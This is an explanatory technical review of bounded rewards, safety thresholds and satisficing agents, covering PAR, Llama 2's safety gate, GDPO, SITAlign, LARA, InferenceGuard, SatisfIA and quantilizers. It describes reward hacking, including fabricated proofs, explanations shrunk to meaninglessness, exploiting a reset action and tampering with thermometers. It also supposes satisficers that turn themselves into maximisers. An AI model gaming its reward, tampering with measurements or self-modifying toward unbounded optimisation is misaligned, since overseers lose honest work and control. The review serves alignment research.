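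Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, directly tested a cap on each response's reward. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, with PPO on the reward min(r, τ), using several values of the cap τ. Lower caps reduced overoptimisation and raised the model's win rate against its starting point, as judged by another language model. A stronger KL penalty had a similar effect.

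They also compared other ways of reshaping the reward. The table gives length-adjusted win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions.

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.1% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the mean | 0.0% |
| Rescaled to between 0 and 1 | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the lead over a reference response | 70.8% |

Clipping failed completely, and the responses grew to more than three times their original length. A likely reason is that the clipping range follows the mean, so the ceiling rises with the model's scores.

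Rescaling did almost as well as the best method, even though it has no threshold. Dividing every reward by ten has the same effect on the optimal policy as multiplying β by ten, so some of the benefit of a bounded reward may come from a stronger KL penalty relative to the reward.

The best method, PAR, uses the reward σ(r − r_ref), where r is the response's score and r_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. This reward never exceeds 1, but a higher score always earns a higher reward. Its slope is 0.25 when the two scores are equal, 0.045 when the response scores three points higher than the reference, and 0.007 when it scores five points higher. Unlike a fixed cap, PAR does not depend on the zero point of the scores, which can differ between prompts.

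The shape of the curve also mattered. A sigmoid shifted to the right, which rose slowly at first and then levelled off abruptly, led to overoptimisation. PAR helped less with GRPO than with PPO. Fu and colleagues take this as a sign that bounded rewards work partly by making scores easier for PPO's second network to predict. This benefit is separate from that of ignoring scores that cannot be trusted.

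A hard cap also discards information, because it can score the best responses no higher than acceptable ones. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) reports that capping the reward r at B, using min(r, B), reduced overoptimisation when the reward guided a model's text generation, but sometimes gave worse results than the uncapped reward. A threshold chosen separately for each prompt did better.

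### Llama 2's switch between safety and helpfulness

The developers of Meta's Llama 2 chat models used a gate to combine two reward models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), they tagged prompts that might draw unsafe answers. The reward for a response was then

- the safety score, if the prompt had a tag or the safety score was below 0.15;
- the helpfulness score, in all other cases.

On an untagged prompt, a response with a safety score of 0.14 and a helpfulness score of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.14. If its safety score rises to 0.16, it passes the threshold and its reward becomes its helpfulness score, 0.9. Raising the safety score further does not increase the reward.

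The switch can also give a less safe response a higher reward. A response with a helpfulness score of 0.05 earns 0.14 if its safety score is 0.14, but only 0.05 if its safety score is 0.16. Using the sum of the two scores above the threshold, instead of the helpfulness score alone, would avoid this.

On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses scoring below 0.15 were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe responses. If the same rates held in training, 45% of unsafe responses to untagged prompts passed the threshold and earned full credit for helpfulness. Training therefore relied heavily on the tags to keep unsafe responses from earning that credit.

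*SafeSearch* (2025) uses a simpler gate to train models that search the web. On prompts from a safety dataset, an unsafe answer gets a fixed negative score, and a safe answer gets a score that rises with how helpful it is within the rules. Answers to ordinary prompts get a separate reward for usefulness. A gate on the final answer does not stop the model from making unsafe searches along the way, so the search queries also get their own reward.

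### GDPO and rewards that depend on other rewards

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines gates with a change to GRPO. When GRPO adds up several rewards before normalising them, it can give different results the same scores. Suppose two responses can each earn 0 or 1 on each of two goals. If their totals are 0 and 1, GRPO gives them normalised scores of −0.71 and 0.71. If their totals are 0 and 2, it gives the same scores, although the second response has met both goals instead of one.

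GDPO normalises each reward separately within the group, adds the results, and normalises the sums again across the whole batch. Before that last step, totals of 0 and 1 still give −0.71 and 0.71, but totals of 0 and 2 give −1.41 and 1.41. (Constrained GRPO, described earlier, separates its scores in a similar way.)

Another of the paper's examples does not work as described. Three responses earn 1, 1 and 0 on the first goal and 0, 0 and 1 on the second. Their totals are equal, so GRPO scores all three zero and the model learns nothing from them. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO would give non-zero scores. It does for each goal separately, but if the goals are weighted equally, each response's two scores add up to zero.

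Separate normalisation still helped in most of the tests. On a tool-calling benchmark, averaged over five runs, it raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and its share of correctly formatted outputs from 76.3% to 80.7%. With a simpler fix, dropping the division by the standard deviation, the model produced no correctly formatted outputs.

The test of gates used mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length reward was much easier to earn, and the model learned it first, which hurt accuracy. Cutting its weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers ran over the limit, but cutting it to 0.25 made a clear difference.

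Liu and colleagues then gave the length reward only to correct answers. The table shows results for DeepSeek-R1-7B on AIME, a difficult school competition.

| Training | Correct | Over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, no gate | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, no gate | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, gate | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, gate | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the gate, the model trained with GDPO was more accurate than the original model, but about one answer in eight ran over the length limit, compared with one in 500 without the gate. This fits the earlier example, because a wrong answer now earns nothing for being short, so the model has less reason to keep its answers short on hard problems.

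The gain was smaller on four other sets of mathematics problems, where adding the gate to GDPO changed accuracy by −0.4 to +1.9 points. Changing the weight had a more predictable effect once the gate was in place, so a developer might use the gate to set the priority and the weight to make fine adjustments.

A gate can also have both a lower and an upper limit. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe images, with rewards for accuracy, coverage and good writing. A model can raise coverage by writing too much, or accuracy by writing too little, so the writing reward counts only if the ratio of the caption's length to a reference caption's falls within a set range. The researchers preferred this to a steady penalty on length differences, which could push captions towards the reference length before the model had explored alternatives. The complete method,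 which also used GDPO's normalisation, improved a 3-billion-parameter model on all three main benchmarks and made its captions about a third longer. CapRL, a rival method, produced captions three times as long as the original model's. They scored higher on answering questions about the image but much lower in head-to-head comparisons.

### Gaming a score within its bounds

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the developer wanted. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) classify bounded rewards as a way to limit optimisation pressure. They also point out that a valid proof and a fabricated argument can get the same score. Capping the reward does not fix this, since that score may be below the cap.

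Suppose a fabricated argument and a valid proof both score 5, and an admission of ignorance scores 1. The reference model writes these 30%, 10% and 60% of the time, respectively. With β = 1 and a cap of 5, the best policy fabricates 73% of the time and gives the valid proof 24% of the time. Lowering the cap to 3 reduces these figures to 62% and 21%, so valid proofs become less frequent in the same proportion as fabrications.

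Language models do take such shortcuts. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes training that rewarded a model for labeling content correctly. The model's explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some had almost no meaning. This happened even though the reward had no extreme scores to pursue. The reward didn't depend on the explanation, so the model could drop it without losing reward.

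A bounded reward can draw an agent away from a task with a larger reward. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) used PPO to train small agents in a grid world, where they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides the reward for finishing, each agent had three "needs" (to see new views, pick things up and open doors), which could grow over time. At each step, the agent also received a reward equal to the decrease in the sum of the squares of its needs. Each need started at 0.5, so this sum started at 0.75. The rewards from needs add up to the starting sum minus the final sum, so an agent could earn at most 0.75 from them in one attempt.

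Metoyer then added an action that reset all the needs to zero. Only 2 of 80 training runs learned the task with this action, compared with 71 of 80 without it. Yet on each of 200 sampled layouts, at the settings used with the reset action, some route to the goal earned a reward of at least 1.46, about twice what an agent could earn without finishing. The best strategy was to use the reset once or twice and then go to the goal.

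The cap worked as designed, but the learning algorithm still failed. The trained agents acted almost at random, so they had not become skilled at exploiting the reset. Instead, the reset seems to have kept them from learning anything else. These were small agents in simple worlds, and a language model that starts with useful abilities might behave differently. With a penalty of 0.1 for each use of the reset, the agents learned to reach the goal in every run, but with a penalty of 0.01 they did so in only 3 of 20.

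## Enforcing thresholds while the model generates text

The methods so far build a threshold into the model during training, so changing it usually requires training again. This is a problem because acceptable levels differ between users and tasks. For example, a hospital pharmacist and a child asking for homework help need different limits on the same harm score.

Developers can instead leave the model unchanged and apply the threshold as it writes. In reranking, also called best-of-N, the model writes N complete responses and a program returns the one with the highest score. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) describes using reranking to serve many users from one model by changing only the score. In constrained decoding, the program adjusts the probabilities of the next token before the response is complete.

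### SITAlign, one token at a time

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies Simon's satisficing to decoding, with a method called SITAlign. The aim is to maximise one main score while each secondary score reaches a threshold. With one secondary score, the program repeats these steps for every token:

1. Draw ten candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities.
2. Estimate the main score Q₁ and the secondary score Q₂ that the finished response would get after each candidate. The estimates follow *Transfer Q Star* (2024), in which an existing trained model completes the response from each candidate and a reward model scores the result.
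3. Use the estimates to calculate a multiplier λ for the threshold.
4. Multiply each candidate's original probability by exp((Q₁ + λQ₂)/β), then rescale the results so that they add up to one.
5. Draw the next token from these probabilities and append it.

Step 4 applies the best policy under a KL penalty to one token instead of a whole response. The right λ is the smallest one that raises the average Q₂ over the candidates to the threshold. Searching for this λ at every token would be slow, so SITAlign approximates it with a formula.

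As printed, the formula can be far off. Suppose two equally likely candidate tokens have the same Q₁, their safety scores are −14 and −10, the threshold is −11 and β is 1. The average safety score is −12, so to meet the threshold, the safer token's probability has to rise from 50% to 75%, which takes a λ of 0.27. The formula gives 0.007, which raises the probability to only 50.7% and the average to −11.97.

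The error comes from replacing the logarithm of a sum with the sum itself in the derivation. The formula therefore divides the shortfall of 1 by the mean squared score, 148, instead of the variance, 4. Adding 12 to both scores and to the threshold leaves the problem unchanged, but the formula then gives 0.25, which is nearly right. The code may calculate λ differently. The published results are win rates, which do not show whether the responses reached the threshold score.

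### Choosing a threshold from judged samples

SITAlign's developers chose a threshold for harmlessness by checking which scores went with acceptable responses. They sampled 20 responses per prompt from Zephyr-7B-β, an open chat model, using test prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF safety dataset. A reward model gave the responses scores between −36 and 0, a range the developers divided into six equal bands. GPT-4 then judged responses from each band. The share judged harmless rose with the score and exceeded 90% among responses scoring at least −12. The developers suggest refining such a threshold with human feedback where it is available.

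This is a practical way to give a number meaning, but the 90% is an average over all responses above −12, including those far above it. If 82% of responses between −12 and −6 are harmless and 98% of those between −6 and 0 are, the overall share is 90% when each band holds the same number of responses. A method that stops raising the score at −12 may leave most responses in the lower band, where only 82% are harmless. It is safer to require an acceptable share of harmless responses in the band just above the threshold, and to repeat the check on responses generated with the threshold applied.

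The test also differs from SITAlign's constraint because GPT-4 judged individual responses, while the constraint applies to an average over possible next tokens. An average of −12 could come from one continuation scoring −2 and another scoring −22.

### SITAlign's results

The main experiments covered three pairs of goals.

| Main goal | Goal with a threshold | Model | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Zephyr-7B-β | PKU-SafeRLHF |
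| Helpfulness | Humour | MPT-7B-Chat | Anthropic-HH |
| Summary quality | Faithfulness | Minotaur-7B | Summarize-from-Feedback |

GPT-4 rated each response alongside one from the baseline model, on a scale of 1 to 10. The "win-tie rate" is the share of comparisons in which the new response was rated at least as high. The developers set the thresholds so that this rate was 50% on the secondary goal, which meant a threshold of −12 for harmlessness.

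The experiments compared SITAlign with MOD, a method from *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) that combines the predictions of differently tuned models using fixed weights. SITAlign had the higher win-tie rate on the main goal in all three experiments. It led on helpfulness by 22.3% in the first and about 10% in the second. MOD scored higher on the secondary goals, including harmlessness.

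The comparison therefore shows two different trade-offs, and SITAlign's is better only for someone who is content with the 50% level. Other weights might have brought MOD to the same level of harmlessness, and comparing the two methods' helpfulness there would have been fairer. A win-tie rate of 50% is also modest, since it means GPT-4 rated the response less harmless than the baseline's in half of the comparisons.

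Raising the threshold lowered helpfulness and at first raised harmlessness, which then levelled off. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* interprets this as evidence that reaching a threshold is enough. Harmlessness may also have levelled off because the ten candidate tokens included nothing safer. The paper leaves open whether thresholds reduce overoptimisation. SITAlign puts no ceiling on the main score, so it could still overoptimise that score.

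### LARA's single multiplier

SITAlign calculates a new multiplier for every token. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) presents LARA, which calculates one multiplier in advance and uses it for every prompt. LARA starts from Safe RLHF's constrained problem, which becomes maximising r − λc once the multiplier λ is fixed.

Like MoCAN, LARA finds λ using scored responses from the unchanged model to a set of calibration prompts. It uses a binary search, which works because the estimated average cost of the best policy never rises as λ increases.

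MoCAN then trains a model with its multiplier, whereas LARA passes r − λc to any existing method for reranking or token guidance.

Chittepu and colleagues used 2,000 calibration prompts with 20 responses each. To allow for differences between these prompts and later ones, they recalculated λ on 10,000 random resamples of the data and chose the 97.5th percentile. This took about two minutes.

### Why the multiplier suits reranking

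LARA limits the cost of complete responses and uses those costs to calculate λ. Reranking also scores complete responses, using r − λc, so it can solve the stated problem. Token guidance needs the probability of each next token under the best policy, which depends on the average of exp((r − λc)/β) over every way the response could continue. Nobody can compute that average, so token-guidance methods score the unfinished text instead.

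Even a perfect forecast of the expected final score can give a token the wrong weight. Suppose a token leads to final scores of 0 and 4 with equal probability, and β is 1. The correct weight is (e⁰ + e⁴)/2, or about 27.8, but using the expected score of 2 gives e², or about 7.4. For this reason, Chittepu and colleagues call token guidance with their multiplier a heuristic.

Reranking is not exact either if it always returns the top response. In the painkiller example at λ = 9, the best policy has a mean harm of 0.70, but the top response out of 20 is almost always A, so reranking gives a mean harm of almost 1. At λ = 11, the top response is almost always C, so reranking gives a mean harm near 0, compared with 0.30 for the best policy. A program could come closer to the best policy by drawing one of the 20 responses at random, with probabilities proportional to exp((r − λc)/β).

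These jumps can average out across many prompts, and the limits held in the experiments. The table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B with the best of 20 responses.

| Limit on average cost | Multiplier | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none | not achievable |

The multiplier grows tenfold between −4.25 and −4.50 because reranking can only choose among responses the model already writes, whereas training could make safer responses more common.

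### LARA against trained models

The main comparison used 1,024 test prompts from BeaverTails and a limit of −4. Released reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project scored the answers. Among the methods that do not retrain the model, reranking with LARA's multiplier of 0.6 gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. Its answers were more helpful than those of SafeDPO, a DPO-style method with a safety constraint, and about as harmless. Safe RLHF did best overall. Reranking without a multiplier gave very harmful answers. A multiplier of 2 made answers less helpful and only slightly safer.

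Token guidance scored lower on helpfulness than the model with no guidance. CD-Q, which trains a separate model to predict the final score from unfinished text, was the best of the three versions. ARGS scores unfinished text with a reward model that was trained on complete responses, not to score fragments.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, reranking matched SafeDPO, but the ratings for reranking hardly changed whether the multiplier was 0, 0.6 or 2. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge. Its ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned models, so both ratings may have mostly reflected general quality. This explanation is plausible, but it leaves learned scores as the only evidence that the multiplier helps. Human judges could show whether readers would notice the extra safety.

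The limits were also less justified than SITAlign's. Chittepu and colleagues set them at −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen2.5-3B, based on the costs that each starting model already achieved. As in HC-RLHF, neither number corresponds to a known level of harm. Instead of limiting the cost score, a developer could choose the multiplier λ directly by reranking with several values, having people judge a sample from each, and keeping the smallest value with acceptable results.

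### What is guaranteed

Neither method guarantees that a particular response meets the threshold. SITAlign's theory bounds how far its Lagrangian falls below the best achievable value, but this does not limit how far a score can fall below its threshold. The part of the theory that covers the approximate multiplier assumes the largest possible error, so the bound would also hold for a multiplier fixed at zero.

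For LARA, Chittepu and colleagues prove that the estimated λ is close to the true one with high probability, given enough prompts and responses per prompt. The proof requires far more of these than are used in practice. Even if all scores lay between −1 and 1, with β = 1 and λ at most 1, the error term for 20 responses per prompt would be about 345, and the theorem applies only when it is below 0.5. Better evidence for LARA is that average cost met every achievable limit in the table.

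That limit still allows safe responses to offset harmful ones. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives each response its own harm budget. Its method, InferenceGuard, generates 128 continuations of 32 tokens each and tracks how much of the budget each has used. It heavily penalises any that have used it up, or that a small trained network predicts will do so. It then keeps the best quarter for the next round.

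According to the paper's theorem, the best policy under an infinite penalty stays within budget with probability one if some policy can. But the actual search uses a large finite penalty and a limited number of continuations. These are the results for Alpaca-7B.

| Method | Average cost | Within budget | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.33 | 29% | 1.1 |
| Best of 500, multiplier of 5 | −1.27 | 52% | 145 |
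| Best of 500, over-budget responses penalised | 0.42 | 66% | 145 |
| Token guidance (ARGS) with a multiplier | −0.85 | 76% | 111 |
| InferenceGuard | −1.01 | 91% | 71 |

Reranking with a multiplier had the lowest average cost in the table, but almost half of its responses went over budget. Penalising over-budget responses directly kept more responses within budget, though its average cost was higher. ARGS stayed within budget more often than either, partly by writing very short answers with low rewards. With Beaver-v3, which Safe RLHF had already trained for safety, InferenceGuard kept every response within budget. The same cost model guided the search and measured the result, so these figures do not test whether the cost model's scores were right.

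### Computing cost

SITAlign needs a lot of compute to estimate future scores. For each token in a 200-token response, the program completes the response 20 times, once for each combination of 10 candidates and two scores. These completions average about 100 tokens, so the total is about 400,000 tokens, or half that if one completion serves for both scores. Reranking 20 responses of the same length takes 4,000 tokens. LARA also needs 40,000 responses for calibration, but only once for each mix of prompts. The same responses can give a multiplier for any limit, so serving users with different limits takes almost no extra compute. Each limit then holds on average over the calibration prompts, which may differ from what a particular user asks.

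Reranking still takes 20 times as much computation as writing a single response, plus the scoring. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) points out that sampling a fixed number of responses wastes computation on easy prompts, and proposes a statistical test for when to stop. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) guides the model only at the few tokens where it is most uncertain about what comes next. It reports that combining this with reranking scored at least as well as reranking alone and took fewer passes through the model.

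## Agents that aim for a target set instead of a maximum

SITAlign maximises helpfulness subject to a minimum harmlessness score, and most of the other methods described so far also maximise something. In another line of research, the agent is instead given a set of acceptable values for one or more measured quantities, and any behaviour that produces values in that set fulfils the task.

### The SatisfIA project

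SatisfIA is a project at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, where the mathematician Jobst Heitzig leads about 15 part-time volunteers. Its members think that maximising a function is unsafe unless the function perfectly matches what people want, and they doubt that anyone can write such a function. They would ask a powerful climate-managing system to keep warming between zero and two degrees without lowering world GDP, instead of maximising a formula that combines the two. They call such a range an aspiration. Usually only one or a few policies achieve a maximum, while many can reach a range, so an agent given a range has some freedom to pick a safer policy.

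SatisfIA distinguishes aspirations from satisficing. A satisficer has a score that it treats as better when higher, but it stops before the maximum. An aspiration can concern a quantity such as temperature, where higher isn't better.

The project also presents aspirations as an answer to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This claim seems too strong. A range removes the reason to push a measure to an extreme, but it doesn't make a bad measure accurate. A temperature range is still a target, and an agent could meet it by tampering with the thermometers.

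### Making an expected total equal a target

In the simplest case there is one quantity, which changes by some amount at each step, and the agent must make its expected total equal a given number. (The earlier painkiller example had a target of this form, a mean helpfulness of 4.)

If the number lies between the lowest and highest expected totals the agent can achieve, a single random draw is enough. The agent maximises for the whole task with some probability p and minimises otherwise. But an agent that used this method to restore the pre-industrial climate might cause either an ice age or runaway warming, with carefully chosen odds. The project's algorithm allows more moderate actions:

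1. Compute the lowest and highest expected totals that are achievable from each state and after each action.
2. Give every action its own target, which is the current target or the nearest value that the action can still achieve.
3. Pick one action whose target is at or below the current one and another whose target is at or above it. Choose between them at random, with probabilities that make their targets average to the current one.
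4. After seeing the outcome, place the new target at the same relative position in the range that is still achievable.

Suppose an agent has two days to buy apples, a bag that holds 16, and a target of 10 apples on average. On the first day, the market sells it either 12 apples or 4, with equal probability. On the second day, it can buy any number that still fits in the bag. Its expected total can be anywhere from 8, if it buys nothing on the second day, to 16, if it always fills the bag. The target of 10 is a quarter of the way up this range.

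After a lucky first day, the agent can buy between 0 and 4 more apples, and a quarter of the way up that range is 1. After an unlucky day, it can buy between 0 and 12, and a quarter of the way up is 3. The table compares this rule with subtracting the apples already bought from the target.

| First day | Total with rescaled target | Total with subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| 12 apples | 12 + 1 = 13 | 12 + 0 = 12 |
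| 4 apples | 4 + 3 = 7 | 4 + 6 = 10 |
| Average | 10 | 11 |

Subtraction misses the target because the lucky agent would have to buy −2 apples. Rescaling always gives an achievable target, and the average comes out right. The lowest possible totals after the two outcomes average 8 and the highest average 16, so points a quarter of the way up each range average 10, which is a quarter of the way from 8 to 16. The same argument, applied backwards from the last step, covers tasks of any length. However, it assumes the model's probabilities are accurate. If the market really sold 12 apples 75% of the time, the average would be 11.5.

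A household might still prefer subtraction, since its totals of 12 and 10 are both closer to the target than 13 and 7. Buying 0 apples after a lucky day and 4 after an unlucky one would give totals of 12 and 8, which average 10 with less spread than 13 and 7. The rescaling rule does not produce this solution.

### Several quantities and a target set

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several quantities. In its example, an agent has to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of oranges and apples, for at most one euro each. If o and a are the expected numbers of oranges and apples, and c is the expected cost in euros, the aspiration set contains every combination in which o ≥ 0, a ≥ 0, o + a = 10 and c ≤ 10. The agent never combines the three quantities into one score. The set defines which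 trade-offs are acceptable, and it must be convex, meaning that any average of two acceptable combinations is also acceptable.

The expected totals achievable from a state form an interval when there is one quantity and a convex shape, called the feasible set, when there are several. The feasible set may have too many corners to compute, so Dima and colleagues work inside a simplex, a simpler shape with one more corner than there are quantities (a triangle for two, a tetrahedron for three). Each corner is the list of expected totals for one reference policy. Any point inside the simplex can be achieved by mixing the reference policies.

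To find reference policies, the program picks an achievable point in the aspiration set and looks for policies whose totals surround it. It computes one policy whose totals lie roughly in a chosen direction from the point, then searches on the opposite side, and stops when some of the policies it has found enclose the point. Dima and colleagues could not prove how long this takes. They tested it on random branching environments with ten steps and about a million possible endings, running 1,000 simulations for each number of quantities from one to eight. With d quantities, the search needed fewer than 2d + 1 policies on average, or fewer than 17 for eight quantities.

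The agent then carries a target set from step to step. It first picks a candidate action by any method the designer likes. For each corner of the simplex, it also picks an action that can move the totals towards that corner, so that it can compensate for the first candidate. For each candidate, it shifts the target set, and shrinks it if necessary, until the set fits within what that candidate can achieve. It then uses linear programming to find probabilities for the candidates that make the first one as likely as possible while keeping the mixture of their sets inside the current target set.

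An example with one quantity shows why shrinking matters. Suppose the target is an expected total between 9 and 11. The freely chosen action can achieve 10.5 to 16, and a compensating action can achieve 0 to 8. Without shrinking, the shifted targets are 10.5 to 12.5 and 6 to 8, and the program must choose the free action with probability exactly 2/3 to get 9 to 11. If the program first halves the width of the target, the shifted targets are 10.5 to 11.5 and 7 to 8, and it can choose the free action with probability up to 6/7. However, the target at the next step is then narrower, which leaves less freedom later. Dima and colleagues suggest a schedule that uses up the freedom evenly and ends with a single point.

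After the action, the program moves the centre of the set to the matching position in the new state's simplex, much as in the apple example. If the set does not fit there, the program shrinks it again. The agent has to remember its current target, so the target acts as an extra part of the state, like the multipliers in the monitoring problem.

Dima and colleagues prove that the expected totals lie in the original aspiration set if the set overlaps the reference simplex and the model of the environment is correct. At every step, the mixture of the new targets lies inside the old target, so the expected totals cannot leave the set.

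Preparing for a task takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions (combinations of a state, an action and a next state). The work at each later step does not depend on the number of states, but it grows in proportion to the number of actions and, for a simplex-shaped target, with at most the fourth power of the number of quantities, so doubling the quantities could multiply the work by 16. An earlier reinforcement learning method for convex targets seems to need up to about 1/ε² rounds of learning for an error of ε, or 10,000 for an error of 0.01. Dima and colleagues expect their approach to need far fewer, if the search for reference policies is as fast in general as it was in their tests.

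### Safety criteria for the free choice

The guarantee holds whichever action the agent freely picks, so a designer can base that choice on safety. Dima and colleagues propose several criteria, including a low "disordering potential", which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried or malfunctioned. When every action has a certain outcome, this is the logarithm of the number of possible futures. An agent with three options at each of ten steps has 59,049 possible futures and a potential of about 11, while an agent with only one possible future has a potential of 0. Preferring a low potential should therefore steer the agent away from positions of great power. Other criteria favour actions that people usually take, or a small variance in the total.

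Dima and colleagues advise against minimising these criteria because that would bring back the extreme optimisation they want to avoid. They suggest choosing actions at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(−β · loss), where the loss is a weighted sum of the criteria. The designer still has to set weights, but only to choose between ways of fulfilling the task.

A criterion can also lead to the extreme actions it is supposed to prevent. The SatisfIA researchers worked through a task in which an agent had a week to end up with 14 apples and could pick or eat at most six a day. One criterion kept the agent's targets away from the extremes of what was achievable. An agent minimising it picked six apples on each of the first two days and two on the third. Another criterion penalised large daily changes, but minimising it made the agent do nothing for four days, pick two apples on the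 fifth, and pick six on each of the last two. Both criteria failed because they took only the next step into account. Disordering potential takes later steps into account, but computing it requires the transition probabilities.

### Aspiration-based Q-learning

The project began with learning instead of planning. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, estimates the total reward that will follow each action in each state. An ordinary Q-learner takes the action with the highest estimate. In a two-month internship with the project, a researcher changed the method to aim at every step for a fixed relative position λ between the lowest and highest estimates.

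This worked as expected in multi-armed bandits, where the agent repeatedly chooses among options with random rewards and its choices do not affect what happens next. The average total rose linearly with λ, so a developer could calculate the λ needed for a given total. In a grid world about boat racing, the relationship was curved. In one small constructed example, the expected total was 20λ², so setting λ to 0.5 gave 5 instead of the intended 10.

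The next version rescaled a target after every step, as in the apple example. It was unstable and worked less well than simple subtraction, probably because rescaling needs accurate estimates, while a maximiser only needs to rank its actions correctly. Suppose two actions lead to totals of 0 and 10, but the agent estimates them as 0 and 5. A maximiser still picks the better one. An agent with a target of 5 should toss a coin, but with these estimates it always takes the second action and gets 10. An agent that uses subtraction copes better with such errors because it notices that it has already received too much and can hold back later.

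A third version learned the lower and upper estimates separately. With a million training steps instead of 100,000, rescaling did as well as subtraction in the bandit and boat-racing tasks. Rescaling still did poorly in an empty grid where the agent had to reach an exit. The policy for the lower estimate seemed to learn to stay in a corner while the policy for the upper estimate headed for the exit, so neither learned much about the places the other visited. After these difficulties, the project moved to planning with a known model.

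A learner may also receive a target that it cannot reach. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies a bandit rule that scores each option by multiplying its share of past trials by how far its average reward is above or below the aspiration level. If two options have average rewards of 0.5 and 0.4 and the level is 0.45, each trial of the better option raises its score, so the agent sticks with it. If the level is 0.6, each trial of either option lowers that option's score, so the agent never stops switching and spends about two thirds of its trials on the better option. A planning program avoids this problem because it can check what is achievable before it starts.

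### Quantilizers and decision transformers

A quantilizer picks at random from the best actions instead of taking the very best. Jessica Taylor developed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, which described it in *New paper* (2015). The designer supplies a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, and the quantilizer draws from the top 10% of it by expected utility. No action becomes more than ten times as likely as before, so the expected harm that the utility function leaves out is at most ten times that of the base distribution. If people would cause a disaster once in a million tries, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 100,000. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to drawing from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, but asks how anyone would estimate the expected error or choose the acceptable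 risk. The bound also weakens over many decisions, since ten separate draws from the top 10% can make a particular sequence ten billion times as likely. A capped reward produces a quantilizer when the cap is the score that marks the top 10% and the KL penalty is tiny, because the responses above the cap keep their original proportions.

Decision transformers are neural networks trained on records of past behaviour to predict the next action from the situation and the total reward that eventually followed. A user then enters the total they want, and the network produces the actions that usually went with it, but nothing checks whether that total is achievable on average. Suppose the records include a bet that pays 100 once in a hundred tries and a safe job that pays 50. Every attempt that ended with 100 began with the bet, so a network given a target of 100 will bet and receive 1 on average.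 The planner described above would find that no policy averages more than 50. Dima and colleagues also consider goals based on a single number too restrictive for many tasks, an objection that applies to quantilizers too.

### Extreme outcomes

The aspiration guarantee covers only expected totals. A shopper who buys 20 pieces of fruit for €20 half the time and comes home with nothing the other half meets the fruit target exactly. Choosing actions that reduce the variance would help, but the guarantee does not require it.

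Dima and colleagues describe a stronger option, in which the measured quantities are the probabilities of events. The designer could require at least a 95% chance of buying between 9 and 11 pieces and at most a 1% chance of spending more than €15. This limits how often bad outcomes occur, much like a rule that at most 1% of responses may be unsafe. However, the model's final states would have to record how much the agent had bought and spent, which makes the model larger. The designer would also have to anticipate each bad event.

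### Satisficers and dangerous plans

Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) raises a different objection. Armstrong considers a satisficer that can modify itself and accepts any plan with a high enough expected utility. Turning itself into a maximiser would often be a simple plan that meets this threshold, so Armstrong expects satisficers to be about as dangerous as maximisers unless their designers find a way to forbid this change.

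A reader's reply gives an example in which a satisficer has to become a maximiser to meet its threshold. A contestant on a game show needs an expected prize of at least 9 paperclips. A coin toss decides whether she gets 8 paperclips or goes on to a round where she is offered 9 and, if she refuses, 10. As a satisficer, she would accept the 9, so her expected prize before the toss is only 8.5. If she turns herself into a maximiser, she will hold out for 10, and her expected prize is 9. Another reader pointed out that a satisficer that chose a whole strategy in advance would hold out for 10 without changing itself. The threshold in this example is also the highest expected prize available, so only a maximising strategy can reach it. With a lower threshold, becoming a maximiser would be one of several acceptable plans, and the worry is that the satisficing rule gives no reason to avoid it.

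An aspiration with an upper limit excludes plans whose expected total is too high, but it can still allow a plan that takes a dangerous action with a low enough probability. Suppose the target is 9 to 11 paperclips and a maximiser would make a million. An agent that builds the maximiser with a probability of 1 in 100,000 and otherwise does nothing has an expected total of 10. The safety criteria have to make such plans unlikely. A quantilizer has some protection because people rarely hand their decisions over to a maximiser. MIRI therefore expects a suitable base distribution to make this plan rare.

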